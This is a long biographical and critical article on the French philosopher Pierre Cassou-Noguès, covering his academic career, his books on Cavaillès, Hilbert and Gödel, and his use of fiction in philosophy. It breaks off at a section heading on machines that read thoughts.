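# Pierre Cassou-Noguès: a career from the philosophy of mathematics to the philosophy of machines

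## Training, research posts and present role

Pierre Cassou-Noguès is a French philosopher and writer, born in Tunis in 1971 and now professor of philosophy at Université Paris 8 Vincennes-Saint-Denis. He began as a historian of modern logic and mathematics. His first books deal with the French philosopher of mathematics Jean Cavaillès, the German mathematician David Hilbert and the logician Kurt Gödel. He now writes about robots, devices that watch over their users, and generative AI.

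Cassou-Noguès's move from mathematics to machines is partly a change of subject, but on his website he explains it through the history of philosophy. His early work concerned Cavaillès, Gaston Bachelard and Michel Foucault, and it led him, he writes, to "the imaginary part of our concepts", roughly the images and stories that people bring to a concept along with its definition. For example, a logician can define a machine exactly, as a finite list of rules for turning one string of symbols into another, but hardly anyone who hears the word "robot" thinks only of that. His recent work follows an imaginary dimension that, in his view, came out of cybernetics and still guides both how engineers develop technical systems and how the public receives them. If he is right, anyone who wants to understand a present-day device has to read the fiction around it as well as the technical papers, and training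 in the history of concepts is reasonable preparation for that.

He started in historical epistemology, the study of knowledge through the history of the sciences, as Cavaillès, Bachelard and Foucault practised it in France. Its practitioners ask how a concept such as number, mass or madness took shape within a body of knowledge and which problems forced it to change, whereas other philosophers would start from what a thinking mind can know. He later came to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s. Its central notion is feedback, in which information about the result so far corrects the next step, as in a thermostat or a hand reaching for a glass.

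Cassou-Noguès took up the philosophy of machines without giving up the philosophy of mathematics. *Pierre Cassou-Noguès*, the CV sheet published by his department at Université Paris 8, lists his research themes as philosophy and fiction, the machine "between science and the imaginary" (especially in cybernetics), and the history of philosophy in twentieth-century France. In 2018 he published an article on mathematical problems in Cavaillès and another called "The Story of the Raven and the Robot".

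His main books fall into three groups:

- On mathematics and logic: *De l'expérience mathématique* (2001), *Hilbert* (2001), *Gödel* (2004) and *Les démons de Gödel* (2007).
- On machines and fiction: *Une histoire de machines, de vampires et de fous* (2007), *Mon zombie et moi* (2010), *Lire le cerveau* (2011) and *Les rêves cybernétiques de Norbert Wiener* (2014).
- On digital technology: *Technofictions* (2019), *La bienveillance des machines* (2022) and Cassou-Noguès and Wagon's *The pyromaniac images*, which he wrote with the artist Gwenola Wagon.

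A few books fall outside all three, among them a novel, *L'hiver des Feltram* (2005), a book in praise of wasting time (2013) and a metaphysics of the seaside (2016). He likes subjects that philosophers have thought about little or badly, and names laziness, phobias and clothing as further examples. He has also worked on several films and installations.

### From the École normale to a chair

From 1991 to 1996 Cassou-Noguès studied mathematics and philosophy at the École normale supérieure in the rue d'Ulm, a small and very selective state school in Paris where many French academics train. In 1995 he passed the agrégation in mathematics, a national competitive examination that recruits secondary school teachers. Future academics often sit the agrégation because it helps them get hired by universities, but French philosophers who hold one usually hold it in philosophy. His mathematical training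 mattered for his later work on Hilbert and Gödel, who did most of their work in proofs, because a historian who cannot follow the proofs has to rely on other people's accounts of them.

He then moved to philosophy for his doctorate, defending a thesis on Cavaillès at Lille in 1999. His supervisor was Jean-Michel Salanskis, a philosopher of mathematics. In 2001 he joined the CNRS (Centre national de la recherche scientifique), the state body that employs scientists and scholars to do research full time. He was a research fellow there until 2011, based in Lille.

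Cassou-Noguès turned towards machines during his ten years at the CNRS, before he moved to Paris 8. He published at least nine books in that decade, counting the novel. The early ones are about mathematicians and philosophers of mathematics. In 2007 he published one book on Gödel and another on machines and vampires, and *Mon zombie et moi*, whose subtitle presents philosophy as fiction, followed in 2010. Having no courses to teach may have left him freer to change subject, though he has not attributed the change to the terms of the job.

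In 2009 he obtained his habilitation, the French qualification above the doctorate. A scholar needs it to supervise doctoral theses and, as a rule, to apply for a full professorship. In 2011 he left the CNRS to become a full professor (*professeur des universités*) at Paris 8, the higher of the two permanent grades in French universities.

Cassou-Noguès himself gives the years he spent at the École normale and the CNRS and the year of his doctorate. The agrégation, the name of his supervisor, the connection with Lille and the habilitation are less certain, because they come from encyclopedia entries and he doesn't mention them on his website. They fit the rest of his career well enough, especially the habilitation, since his chair would be hard to explain without it.

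According to Université Paris 8's *Master de philosophie* (2026), the brochure for 2026–27, Foucault founded Cassou-Noguès's department in 1969 as part of an experimental university centre at Vincennes, and Gilles Deleuze, Jean-François Lyotard and Jacques Rancière all taught there. Its members still make a point of working at philosophy's borders with the sciences, the arts and politics, which makes it a relatively hospitable place in the French system for someone who argues through invented stories and makes films with artists. Some of his colleagues also write about technology. In 2026–27, Anne Alombert and Michèle Cohen-Halimi teach a course on Bernard Stiegler, the best-known French philosopher of technology of the past generation, and the visiting professor Alberto Toscano gives a seminar on artificial intelligence and abstraction.

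### What he holds in 2026

In the July 2026 brochure, Université Paris 8 lists Cassou-Noguès among the permanent staff who may supervise master's theses. He teaches two master's courses that year, both in the autumn semester: "Wittgenstein et le temps" (Wittgenstein and time), which he gives alone, and "Futurs et fins du monde" (futures and ends of the world), which he shares with Leonardo Moreira. He runs neither the department nor the master's degree. He was previously jointly responsible for a master's programme with Lomonosov Moscow State University, but the department's list of partners no longer includes a Russian university.

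He is also a senior member of the Institut universitaire de France, according to the author note in his book with Wagon. The Institut is a state scheme, dating from 1991, that gives academics research time while they stay at their own universities. An international jury picks about 200 people a year for five-year appointments, each with a research grant of 15,000 euros a year, according to the University of Montpellier (2024). Members also give up two thirds of their normal teaching, according to the Université de Strasbourg (2025). There are junior and senior members, and the senior places go to established scholars.

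The author note gives no start date for his own term. The university's CV sheet, on which the most recent book is from 2022, has no entry for the Institut. If that means he was not yet a member, his five years began in 2022 or later and run into 2027 at the earliest, so the title would be current. However, the CV may be incomplete. His light timetable for 2026–27 fits a reduced teaching load, but this is weak evidence because a master's brochure would not list any undergraduate courses he teaches.

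At Paris 8 he belongs to the department's research unit, the LLCP, or *Laboratoire d'études et de recherches sur les logiques contemporaines de la philosophie*. French universities call such units laboratories in every discipline. The university's English page on the unit translates "logiques" as "approaches". The word has nothing to do with formal logic, though readers who know him as a historian of logic might assume it does. Under its internal rules (*Règlement interne*), the unit exists to further philosophical research from the standpoint of contemporary questions. This includes research on movements of emancipation, exchanges between disciplines, and the passage of knowledge between what the university calls "epistemological rationality and fictional experimentation".

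Cassou-Noguès's own group works on this last subject. Its name is "Grammars: Comparisons, Fictions, Rationalities" on the English page, which mentions a 2013 conference and seems to date from the years after it. By the time of the CV sheet, he led a theme titled "Fictions et rationalités : techniques, écologies, politiques". The later title keeps fiction and rationality but replaces grammars and comparisons with technology, ecology and politics. This change matches the direction of his books, though it is weak evidence, since such titles are often chosen partly to please evaluators. It is uncertain whether he still leads the theme in 2026, because the department now lists the laboratory's three research teams without naming their leaders.

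He was also joint head of the whole laboratory, from 2019 to 2024 according to Université Paris 8. The handover may have come slightly later, because the university's master's brochure for 2024–25 still listed him and Ninon Grangé as the two heads. The following year's brochure, *Master « Philosophie »* (2025), lists Grangé and Guillaume Sibertin-Blanc, who are also in charge in 2026–27. So he is again an ordinary member of the laboratory, with a professor's chair and, very probably, the extra research time that the Institut provides.

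Outside Paris 8, his main responsibility is co-editing *SubStance*, an American journal of literary and cultural theory with a strong interest in French writing. Johns Hopkins University Press publishes it. According to Wikipedia's *SubStance*, the journal was founded in 1971, is peer-reviewed and has three issues a year. Cassou-Noguès was on the editorial team by January 2019, when *Introduction the editors of substance* (Bell, Cassou-Noguès, Harris and Méchoulan, 2019) opened the journal's forty-eighth volume.

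His connection with the journal is older. He wrote the introduction to its 2016 issue on neuroscience and fiction, which also contains his article "The Syndrome of the Thermometer", and he introduced the 2018 issue, "Dismantling the Man-Machine", where the raven and the robot appear. He was trying out in English, before readers of literary theory, some of the ideas he was developing in French books for a general public. The journal suits such mixed work. For its fiftieth anniversary, the editors put together an issue on breathing. One of them explained in *50th anniversary issue of SubStance*, a notice for the Society for Literature, Science and the Arts, that they had asked for short pieces in literary, visual and digital styles that go beyond the norms of academic writing.

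He is also affiliated with GEODE, a research centre on the geopolitics of the digital world, which profiles him under "Cyber Policy and Digital Affairs", among people who study networks, states and security. GEODE's *Pierre Cassou-Noguès* is undated and only a few lines long, but it gives the most practical description of his work on technology. He tries to measure the effect of new devices on our "life forms", and their ethical and political consequences, by comparing the devices with concepts from the philosophical tradition and images from literature. "Life forms" here is surely the "form of life" of Ludwig Wittgenstein, whom he is teaching this year, meaning the shared practices within which words and judgements make sense. On that reading, he wants to know which of those practices change once people have a device in their homes, and whether the words they used before still fit.

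## Books on Cavaillès, Hilbert and Gödel

### Cavaillès and the philosophy of the concept

Jean Cavaillès (1903–1944) built his philosophy on a close study of the mathematics of his day. In 1938 he published two books, one on how set theory took shape and one on the axiomatic method. He then joined the Resistance, and the Germans shot him in early 1944. A third book, *Sur la logique et la théorie de la science*, came out in 1947. The eminent logicians Alonzo Church and Evert Beth reviewed his work, as Cassou-Noguès recalls in *Signs, figures and time* (2006), but readers outside France gradually forgot it, partly because his prose is difficult. Histories of French philosophy still mention Cavaillès constantly, but according to Matt Hare, in *The philosophy of the concept and the specificity of mathematics*, they rarely quote more than a few stock phrases.

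The most famous phrase comes at the end of the posthumous book, where Cavaillès writes that a theory of science has to come from a philosophy of the concept, because a philosophy of consciousness cannot provide one. By a philosophy of consciousness he means one that explains mathematics through the acts of a subject, the "I" that counts, judges and infers, as Immanuel Kant and Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, did. Cavaillès wants to start from mathematical concepts and the problems that lead from one theory to the next. The Greeks, for example, found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the diagonal of a square whose side is 1. Somebody had to notice this, but anyone who followed the reasoning would find the same gap in the theory of ratios, whatever went on in their head.

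Cavaillès also rejects two familiar explanations of how mathematics develops, as Dominique Pradelle explains in *Cavaillès ou la disparition du sujet ?* (2020). Crediting a discovery to genius names a hidden talent but doesn't connect the new theory to the old one. Journals and learned societies can help explain when a discovery came, but not why this theory was the answer to that problem. Cavaillès therefore calls the development of mathematics necessary, meaning that the state of a theory, with its gaps, accounts for what comes next.

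Such necessity is much easier to see in hindsight, and Cavaillès himself wrote of the unexpected turns that mathematics takes. It is also unclear how much of the subject he rejects. Pradelle asks whether he rejects only the psychological subject, with its private mental processes, or every kind of subject, and the famous lines don't settle the question. In a letter of 1942, which Pradelle quotes in *Vers une genèse a-subjective des idéalités mathématiques*, Cavaillès says he is trying to define himself "a little against" Husserl, which suggests only a partial break.

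Cassou-Noguès's first book on Cavaillès, *De l'expérience mathématique* (2001), is about what mathematicians do if Cavaillès's view is right. He starts with theories that have an obvious counterpart in the world, such as counting or plane geometry. Problems in these theories force mathematicians to use abstract procedures that have no such counterpart. Cassou-Noguès argues that these procedures remain part of mathematics, open new fields, and end up explaining the theory they came from. Complex numbers are an example. In the sixteenth century, the formula for solving cubic equations produced square roots of negative numbers even when the solution was an ordinary number like 4, so algebraists had to calculate with them. Later mathematicians used the same numbers to explain facts about ordinary functions that had looked arbitrary.

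As Cassou-Noguès reads him, Cavaillès holds that when mathematics goes beyond anything we can see or count, its rules have to come from signs rather than from objects. Formalising a theory means choosing symbols and setting rules for combining and transforming them, and these rules define both the operations and the things operated on. Cavaillès concludes that the meaning of a sign is simply the way to use it. Cassou-Noguès compares this to the way a child learns to speak, by picking up the differences between words and how to use them, without a table that pairs each word with a meaning.

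*Signs, figures and time* sets out the argument for this in detail, starting from Kant. Kant held that nobody can discover what the angles of a triangle add up to by analysing the concept of a triangle. One has to draw the triangle, add a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side, and look. He called this a construction in intuition, and thought that logic needed no construction and so showed pure thinking at work. Hilbert then compared arithmetical signs to written figures, and in his formal systems logic too became a matter of handling signs. Cavaillès reasons that a written proof is therefore as much a construction as the triangle, so logic no longer shows pure thinking at work, and philosophers have lost their reason for supposing that there are thoughts distinct from the signs. He also moves the constructions out of the space and time of our senses, where Kant had put them,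 and into structures that the history of mathematics produces.

This is a good argument against Kant's reason for believing in pure thought, though it leaves open whether there are others. One might be the feeling of having an idea before finding a notation for it, but Cassou-Noguès sets such experiences aside because the question for Cavaillès is whether anyone can isolate what pure thought produces. Cassou-Noguès doesn't try to defend the conclusion. He says he wants to make it clear and perhaps useful, and that this is already demanding work with Cavaillès.

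He returned to Cavaillès much later, in *Un laboratoire philosophique* (2017) and in a 2018 article on mathematical problems in the journal *Angelaki*. The book's title echoes a remark by Léon Brunschvicg, an older French philosopher, that history is the philosopher's laboratory. Cassou-Noguès takes this to mean that philosophers can test and correct ideas about reason or knowledge by studying what happened in the sciences. In the article, problems mark the points where one theory breaks off and another with different operations begins. They also give the history of mathematics its continuity, because the new theory takes over the old one's problem. His article *Where am I?* (2012) moves from Cavaillès to fiction by asking where the mind is if it is no longer in consciousness.

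### Hilbert's programme and the incompleteness theorems

The short book *Hilbert* (2001) belongs to a series of introductions. David Hilbert (1862–1943) made the University of Göttingen the centre of world mathematics in the early twentieth century. In an essay on Hilbert and Husserl, who were colleagues there, Cassou-Noguès describes what he calls the abstract method. Hilbert's axioms for geometry state only the relations between points and lines, so anything that stands in those relations counts as a point or a line.

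Hilbert then used this method to give mathematics a foundation. Mathematicians reason all the time about infinite collections as if these existed complete, and paradoxes in set theory around 1900 had made some of them nervous about it. He wanted to justify such reasoning without assuming that the infinite exists. His programme had two steps:

- Turn each mathematical theory into a formal system, that is, a set of axioms and rules from which theorems follow mechanically. A proof is then a finite pattern of symbols, which anyone can check without knowing what the symbols mean.
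- Prove that no such pattern ends in a contradiction, using only "finitist" reasoning, which never treats an infinite collection as complete.

The second step was reasonable to attempt, even though there are infinitely many proofs to check. A chess player can show, without going through every possible game, that a bishop starting on a white square will never reach a black one, because each legal move keeps the bishop on its colour. Hilbert hoped to find a similar feature in arithmetic, one that all the axioms have, that every rule preserves, and that "0 = 1" lacks.

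In 1931 Kurt Gödel (1906–1978), then a young logician in Vienna, published two theorems that put an end to this hope, at least in its original form. People often state them too broadly, so the conditions are worth giving in full:

- **First theorem.** Take a formal system that is consistent, whose axioms a machine could list, and which contains a modest amount of arithmetic with addition and multiplication. Then some statement of arithmetic is such that the system can neither prove nor refute it.
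- **Second theorem.** If such a system also contains a little more arithmetic, including some proof by induction, it cannot prove the arithmetical statement that expresses its own consistency.

To prove the first theorem, Gödel gave each formula and each proof a number, which turned questions about proofs into questions about numbers. He then built a statement, G, that is true exactly when the system has no proof of G. If the system did prove G, it could also prove that this proof exists, and it would contradict itself. So a consistent system has no proof of G, which makes G true. To show that the system can't refute G either, Gödel assumed omega-consistency, which is stronger than consistency. A system lacks it if it proves, one number at a time, that 0, 1, 2 and so on all have some property, and also proves that some number doesn't. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser used a different statement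 to show that ordinary consistency is enough.

Each of the conditions is necessary. An inconsistent system proves every statement. Arithmetic with addition but no multiplication has a complete set of axioms. Taking every truth of arithmetic as an axiom would also give a complete system, but no machine could list the axioms. G is unprovable only in the system it came from. Anyone can add it as a new axiom, although the enlarged system will then have an unprovable statement of its own.

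Cassou-Noguès draws the usual conclusion that no finitist argument can prove the consistency of a system containing elementary arithmetic, so Hilbert's original programme must be abandoned. Strictly, this assumes that the system can reproduce every finitist argument, which most logicians accept. He adds that Hilbert turned a philosophical question about foundations into a branch of mathematics, proof theory, which is still active. Gerhard Gentzen proved arithmetic consistent in 1936 by going beyond finitist methods, and Gödel proposed his own extension of them in 1958.

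### Gauthier's reviews

Yvon Gauthier, a philosopher of logic at the Université de Montréal, reviewed both short books and disliked the first. In his 2002 review, *Pierre Cassou-Noguès, Hilbert, Paris, Les Belles Lettres*, he calls the presentation too simple and says that Cassou-Noguès is plainly no logician and has read little of Hilbert. His most substantial complaint is about the treatment of Leopold Kronecker, a mathematician who distrusted the infinite. Cassou-Noguès repeats the commonplace that Kronecker wrote little, although his collected works fill five volumes. He also traces Hilbert's finitism to criticisms by Henri Poincaré, although Hilbert acknowledged a debt to Kronecker. Gauthier responds only with sarcasm to an appendix that compares Gentzen with Jacques Derrida.

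Gauthier also found an error about the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. According to the book, Gödel proved in 1938 that this hypothesis is independent of the usual axioms of set theory, meaning that they can neither prove nor refute it. Gödel had shown only that they can't refute it. Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they can't prove it either. The error is serious in an introduction to the subject, but Cassou-Noguès got the point right in his later articles.

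*Gödel* (2004) was much better received. It opens in the infinite library of Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel" and uses it to teach the diagonal method. Given any numbered list of infinite strings of digits, one can write a new string that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it isn't on the list. In the book, Poincaré and Hilbert visit the library as readers, then Gödel arrives and shows that some books are missing. Gauthier, in *Pierre Cassou-Noguès, Gödel, Les Belles Lettres* (2005), found this very effective teaching. He judged the account of the incompleteness proof rigorous enough to give a fair idea of it, and the whole book an excellent introduction.

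Gauthier still had a list of corrections. Cassou-Noguès doesn't distinguish first-order logic, which generalises only over objects, from second-order logic, which also generalises over their properties. The distinction matters because the usual axioms of arithmetic describe a single structure only in second-order logic. He also calls one of Gödel's models of set theory "constructive", but the correct term is "constructible", and the model isn't constructive. Some of Gauthier's other objections reflect his own position. Gauthier thinks an "internal" proof of the consistency of arithmetic is possible, and refers readers to his own paper on the subject, whereas Cassou-Noguès supposes that one has to accept an actual infinite. Most logicians would agree with Cassou-Noguès at least that the proof has to use something from outside the system.

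### Gödel's unpublished papers

Cavaillès excludes any reference to mathematical objects outside mathematical activity. His friend Albert Lautman thought that this left too little for mathematics to be true of. In *Commentaire sur Emmanuel Barot* (2010), Cassou-Noguès compares Lautman's difficulty to a dilemma that the philosopher Paul Benacerraf set out in 1973. If mathematical statements are true because they describe ideal objects outside space and time, it is hard to see how we could know anything about those objects. If we start from how people come to know mathematics, we have trouble explaining what makes it true. Cavaillès takes the second approach, while Gödel accepted ideal objects and had a strange theory of how we know them.

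Most of the evidence for it is in Gödel's Nachlass, the papers he left behind. His widow Adele gave them to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and *What Have We Learned From the Gödel Nachlass* (Dawson, 2021) reports that they arrived in a jumble. They include fourteen philosophical notebooks, which Gödel filled mostly between 1940 and 1946 in Gabelsberger, an old German shorthand. Cassou-Noguès worked in the archive during three stays between 2004 and 2006. He read the notebooks through Cheryl Dawson's draft transcription, which covered about half of them, and he warns readers to treat it with care. Crocco and Engelen later gave the first detailed description of the notebooks in *Kurt Gödel's Philosophical Remarks (Max Phil)*. The notebooks begin as an intellectual diary and grow into an outline of a metaphysics.

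Cassou-Noguès published *Gödel and the question of the 'objective existence' of mathematical objects* in 2005 and *Le continu et les intuitions mathématiques*, on how we might perceive such objects, in 2009. The later article shows that Gödel changed his mind. In 1939 he thought that set theory might split into rival systems, like Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry, with mathematicians free to choose between them. From about 1940 he believed in a mathematical reality that makes axioms true or false, and in an intuition that gives us access to it.

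Gödel argued, partly from his second incompleteness theorem, that axioms have to be true. He thought that we could treat them as mere conventions only if we could prove them consistent by secure reasoning that doesn't depend on them, and he took the theorem to rule this out. In his view, we accept axioms either because we see that they are true or because they work well, as with hypotheses in physics.

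Cassou-Noguès argues that "intuition" covers three different things in Gödel:

- Concrete intuition deals with small finite collections and with shapes. In it a line isn't made of points, since points are only limits between its parts.
- Idealised intuition is behind set theory. A set exists if some possible mind could run through all its members. For infinite sets this mind would have to live in a kind of time longer than ours, and in one notebook Gödel wonders whether a being could remember having done infinitely many things.
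- Abstract intuition grasps concepts. Gödel compares it to seeing an animal from far off and then close up, and he sometimes describes it as a sixth sense.

Gödel never sets out this division himself. It relies heavily on one remark that the logician Hao Wang recorded from a conversation with him, and Cassou-Noguès admits that the remark is far from clear. But the division explains how Gödel could say both that our intuition is limited to something small and that it supports the theory of infinite sets.

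Gödel conjectured that abstract intuition has a sense organ. He asked why mathematicians need formulas if they perceive mathematical objects directly, since nobody has to paint a landscape to see it. He answered that an organ in the brain, close to the language centres, handles abstract impressions, but does so poorly unless marks or words accompany them. He doesn't explain how something outside space and time could act on the brain, at least in the papers available in 2009.

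### The argument about minds and machines

The organ also fits badly with Gödel's best-known philosophical argument, which concerns Turing machines, the idealised computers that Alan Turing defined in 1936. As Cassou-Noguès reconstructs it, the argument runs as follows:

1. By the first incompleteness theorem, any Turing machine that proves only truths of arithmetic will leave some problem about whole-number equations undecided.
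2. So either there are such problems that the human mind can never decide, or no Turing machine is equal to the mind.
3. The mind can answer every question that it can ask.
4. Therefore the mind surpasses every Turing machine.
5. The brain, to all appearances, is a finite machine, made up of neurons and their connections.
6. Therefore the mind does not reduce to the brain.

Everything after the second step depends on the third, a declaration of faith in reason that the theorem does not support. Anyone willing to admit that we will never solve some problems can stop at the either/or, and even the either/or assumes an idealised mathematician who never contradicts himself. The fifth step is a claim about biology that Gödel adopts without argument.

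Cassou-Noguès is more interested in how the conclusion affects the rest of Gödel's thought. Abstract intuition has to do what no machine can, or the mind couldn't answer all its questions. Yet Gödel also ties it to an organ, and an organ in the brain would be part of a machine. Time raises a similar problem. Gödel describes understanding a concept as instantaneous, because God and the angels do mathematics outside time and ours has to be the same mathematics. But anything that happens in an organ takes time. Cassou-Noguès suggests that intuition might depend on the organ without the organ's workings reflecting it exactly. He doesn't claim that Gödel thought of this, and leaves open whether Gödel had a system that would reconcile these ideas or only fragments of one.

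Gödel also concluded that if the mind isn't the brain, it may outlive the brain. He believed that we will live in other worlds after this one.

### *Les démons de Gödel*

Gödel spent time in psychiatric institutions from the 1930s, became increasingly paranoid, and starved to death in 1978. *Les démons de Gödel* (2007), subtitled *Logique et folie* (logic and madness), examines how his logic, philosophy and delusions were connected. It uses the unpublished papers and his letters to his mother, and includes a chapter on Emil Post, another logician with a history of mental illness.

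Gödel wrote that an electron or a piece of stone has experiences, and he believed that angels and demons exist. In a patient, these beliefs would look like symptoms of mental illness. But Gödel took his metaphysics largely from the seventeenth-century philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who held that everything consists of "monads", simple mind-like substances, each with its own perceptions. Historians of philosophy don't call Leibniz mad. So Cassou-Noguès asks whether Gödel was mad or a Leibnizian, and Jean-Michel Kantor, who reviewed the book in *Gödel et le tambour de Dada*, adds that he may have been both.

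Kantor calls the reconstructions completely conjectural, but thinks they offer an original view of genius and madness. He took his title from one of these conjectures. In the 1960s Gödel saw a psychoanalyst in New York called Hulbeck, who, as Richard Huelsenbeck, had been a spokesman for Dada in Germany and had called himself its drummer. Cassou-Noguès suggests that Hulbeck inspired some of Gödel's ideas, which is possible but would be very hard to prove.

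Kantor also thinks that the book should have stressed more strongly how little follows from the theorems alone. Incompleteness doesn't imply platonism (the view that mathematical objects exist independently of us), a limit on all knowledge, or the existence of God. Gödel reached his philosophy by adding assumptions. Kantor is right about this, and the argument about minds and machines is a clear example. He is less careful with the theorem itself, which he summarises as the claim that every formalisable system contains unprovable truths, since arithmetic with addition alone can be formalised and contains none.

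The Colombian philosopher of mathematics Fernando Zalamea, in *Los Demonios de Gödel* (2009), is far more enthusiastic. He finds the evidence from the manuscripts overwhelming, and places Cassou-Noguès as the latest in a line of French philosophers of mathematics that includes Cavaillès and Lautman. Zalamea is a sympathetic reader, since he has edited Lautman's work. He especially likes the book's form, in which Cassou-Noguès writes about himself in the first person, grows uneasy among the manuscripts, and feels Gödel's ghosts coming after him. Kantor also mentions an imaginary dialogue with Gödel in the archives. Such passages are not evidence about Gödel, and readers have to distinguish them from the quotations.

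## Machines, fiction and Norbert Wiener

### How the subject changed

Cassou-Noguès published two books in 2007, and he wrote *Une histoire de machines, de vampires et de fous* before *Les démons de Gödel*. He gives the order in the foreword to *La ville aux deux lumières* (2009), a philosophical fiction he wrote in the summer of 2005. The fiction follows on, he writes, from a first attempt to deal with the imaginary in *Une histoire de machines*. His work on logic and his work on the imaginary therefore overlapped for some years. He had probably drafted the machines book by the summer of 2005, about a year after his introduction to Gödel and while he was still going to Princeton to read Gödel's notebooks.

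The machines book consists of six "meditations", the first only four pages long, and two supplements. The number is surely a reference to René Descartes's *Meditations* of 1641, which also has six. Descartes tries to doubt everything he can, and in doing so he mentions two of the three figures in Cassou-Noguès's title. He describes madmen who believe they have bodies of glass, and he wonders how he knows that the hats and coats passing under his window don't cover automata.

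The vampire is new, and the 2008 foreword suggests why Cassou-Noguès uses it. He argues there that the "I" is never among the things it experiences. Sentences come into my head and I feel my heart beating, but I don't find myself there as one more item. I recognise my face in the mirror, yet I might have had another one, and a surgeon who opened my body would find only flesh. Cassou-Noguès therefore calls the subject "absent", and a vampire, who in the usual stories has no reflection, illustrates this well. On this reading, the machine would be something that behaves like me with nobody inside, and the madman would be someone who is sure who he is but wrong. Cassou-Noguès wrote this account shortly after the machines book, so it is a reasonable guide to the earlier work, but it doesn't prove what role each figure plays there.

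The machines book left him asking how much fiction can do in philosophy and how the sciences are related to the imaginary. He took up the second question in *Les démons de Gödel* and the first in *La ville aux deux lumières*, where a narrator describes his experience as if from a desert island and then follows a burglar in search of a face. By 2008 he was comparing *La ville aux deux lumières* to an old photograph. He also thought that telling everything as a story kept the philosopher from ever speaking in his usual language. His later books mostly alternate between stories and exposition.

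### Where is the subject?

In his short 2012 article "Where am I?", Cassou-Noguès gives philosophical reasons for moving from Cavaillès to fiction. Cavaillès sees mathematics as work with signs, which gives the mind a place of a sort, in the signs and the theories they belong to. But this view locates the mathematics without identifying the person doing it, because a proof is the same for everyone who reads it and contains nothing specific to any one of them.

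He then turns to the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan (1901–1981) and his reading of Descartes. Descartes concluded from "I think" that he existed, and then that he was a thinking thing. Lacan draws only the first conclusion. On his reading, I am certain of existing only while I think or say so, and the word "I" points to the speaker without describing anyone. This makes the question of place harder, because a thing can have a location, but it is unclear how something that appears only in the act of speaking could have one.

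Cassou-Noguès next tries a cosmological hypothesis from Alfred North Whitehead, a mathematician who became a metaphysician. Whitehead thought that the world consists of events, each of which takes in the others from its own position. If points of view are part of nature, a subject might have a place among them. But any such theory describes all the points of view from outside, so I can't learn from it which one is mine. In the end, Cassou-Noguès prefers to leave the question to fiction. A first-person story puts the "I" in a particular room and a particular body, and the next story can put it somewhere else.

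The article's argument is weakest where it moves away from Cavaillès. He left out the "I" on purpose, so its absence is a gap only for someone who already thinks that philosophy has to account for it. Cassou-Noguès had also been writing philosophical fiction for at least seven years, so the article is better read as a justification after the fact than as a record of how he changed his mind. The same journal, *Intellectica*, published his article on Gödel's mathematical intuitions and another on time and memory in cybernetics, so its readers could see his interests changing.

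### The conceptual use of fiction

Cassou-Noguès describes his approach as "a conceptual use of fiction". He uses stories, his own or other people's, to find out what a concept allows and where it breaks down.

He thinks philosophers have always done this, mostly without admitting it. The English philosopher G. E. Moore gave "this is a hand" as an example of something certain, and Wittgenstein replied that only a philosopher would raise such a question. Cassou-Noguès asks why Moore picked a hand. Nobody wonders how they know their stomach is theirs. But a hand can drum on the table without our meaning it to, and many stories, like Guy de Maupassant's "La main d'écorché", are about hands that no longer belong to anyone. In his view, such images lead philosophers to some problems and away from others.

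A story has two uses in this method. The more ordinary one is to separate what is essential in an experience from what is accidental. We can imagine seeing with eyes of another colour, or with transparent eyes, but not seeing from no position at all, so the colour of the eyes is accidental and having a point of view is essential. The other use is to give a figure to something that never appears by itself, such as the absent subject. Cassou-Noguès compares a story used in this second way to the triangle that Kant's geometer has to draw.

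*Mon zombie et moi* (2010) is Cassou-Noguès's fullest use of fiction as a philosophical method. It opens with a man whose head has been separated from his body but stays conscious and directs the body from a distance. In his English summary, *My Zombie and I*, Cassou-Noguès lists other thought experiments about whether a person could be invisible or untouchable, live in a painting, or consist of several pieces. He takes some of his material from Edgar Allan Poe, H. G. Wells and Philip K. Dick, and reads Descartes's *Meditations* as if it were science fiction. His working hypothesis, which Christophe Béal quotes in *La fiction, outil philosophique* (2011), is that narrative fiction "determines the possible". If readers can go along with a story, the situation in it is possible in the sense that matters to him.

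The invisible man shows how this works. In Wells's 1897 novel, Griffin walks about London seeing people who can't see him. Readers follow this easily, and the word "see" never stops making sense. So being visible is not part of what we mean by seeing, even though everyone we know who can see can also be seen. Griffin still has a position, since he has to turn round to look behind him and people bump into him.

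Béal reports that Cassou-Noguès finds a man who can touch things but can't be touched much harder to accept than an invisible man. When I press on a table, the table presses on me. Seeing can go one way only, but touching apparently can't, even though "invisible" and "intangible" look like parallel words. From a series of such cases he concludes that I need at least a minimal embodiment, because to tell what happens to me I have to be somewhere and be affected by something. He therefore rejects both a pure soul and a materialism that explains the subject away.

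These fictions don't settle questions of fact. A completely transparent man would be blind, because his eyes would absorb no light, but Wells's readers don't mind. We learn nothing about nerves from the headless zombie. Cassou-Noguès agrees that his characters may be scientifically impossible.

A reader's willingness to go along with a story doesn't guarantee that the story is consistent. Someone could write a gripping novel about a logician who finds a complete and consistent list of axioms for arithmetic that a machine could print out, even though Gödel's first theorem rules out such a list. The method is more reliable for experiences like seeing and touching, where readers have to imagine living through the situation rather than just take the author's word for it.

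Failures of imagination are weaker evidence still, since a better writer might succeed. In the film *Ghost* (1990), people walk through a dead man who nevertheless learns to push a coin up a door. He is very close to the intangible man, and audiences accepted him. Cassou-Noguès could answer that the coin still pushes back against the ghost's finger. He also allows for such cases in principle, because he thinks that what people can imagine changes over time and that any metaphysics built on it is provisional. He is candid about this, but if a film can change what people can imagine, he has found out only what an audience can imagine at a certain date, and "essential" is too strong a word for that.

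Béal regrets that the book has nothing on cinema, and *Ghost* suggests that the omission matters. He also asks why nearly all the stories are extraordinary ones, when Marcel Proust or Henry James has at least as much to teach about the self. The complaint is fair, since zombies and invisible men raise questions about bodies and identity but few about memory, jealousy or self-deception. Béal's most serious worry is that if philosophers built the modern idea of the subject out of stories, its problems might be products of the imagination too. Cassou-Noguès replies that a story can uncover a situation in which a philosophical problem makes sense. He presents this as the opposite of Wittgenstein's approach, which was to invent strange situations to show how far such problems are from ordinary life. Béal doubts that the two approaches are so far apart, since many of the philosophers who brought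 literature back into ethics claim to follow Wittgenstein. On the whole he likes the book and values it for its method, though he finds its view of the subject not especially new.

### Machines that read thoughts

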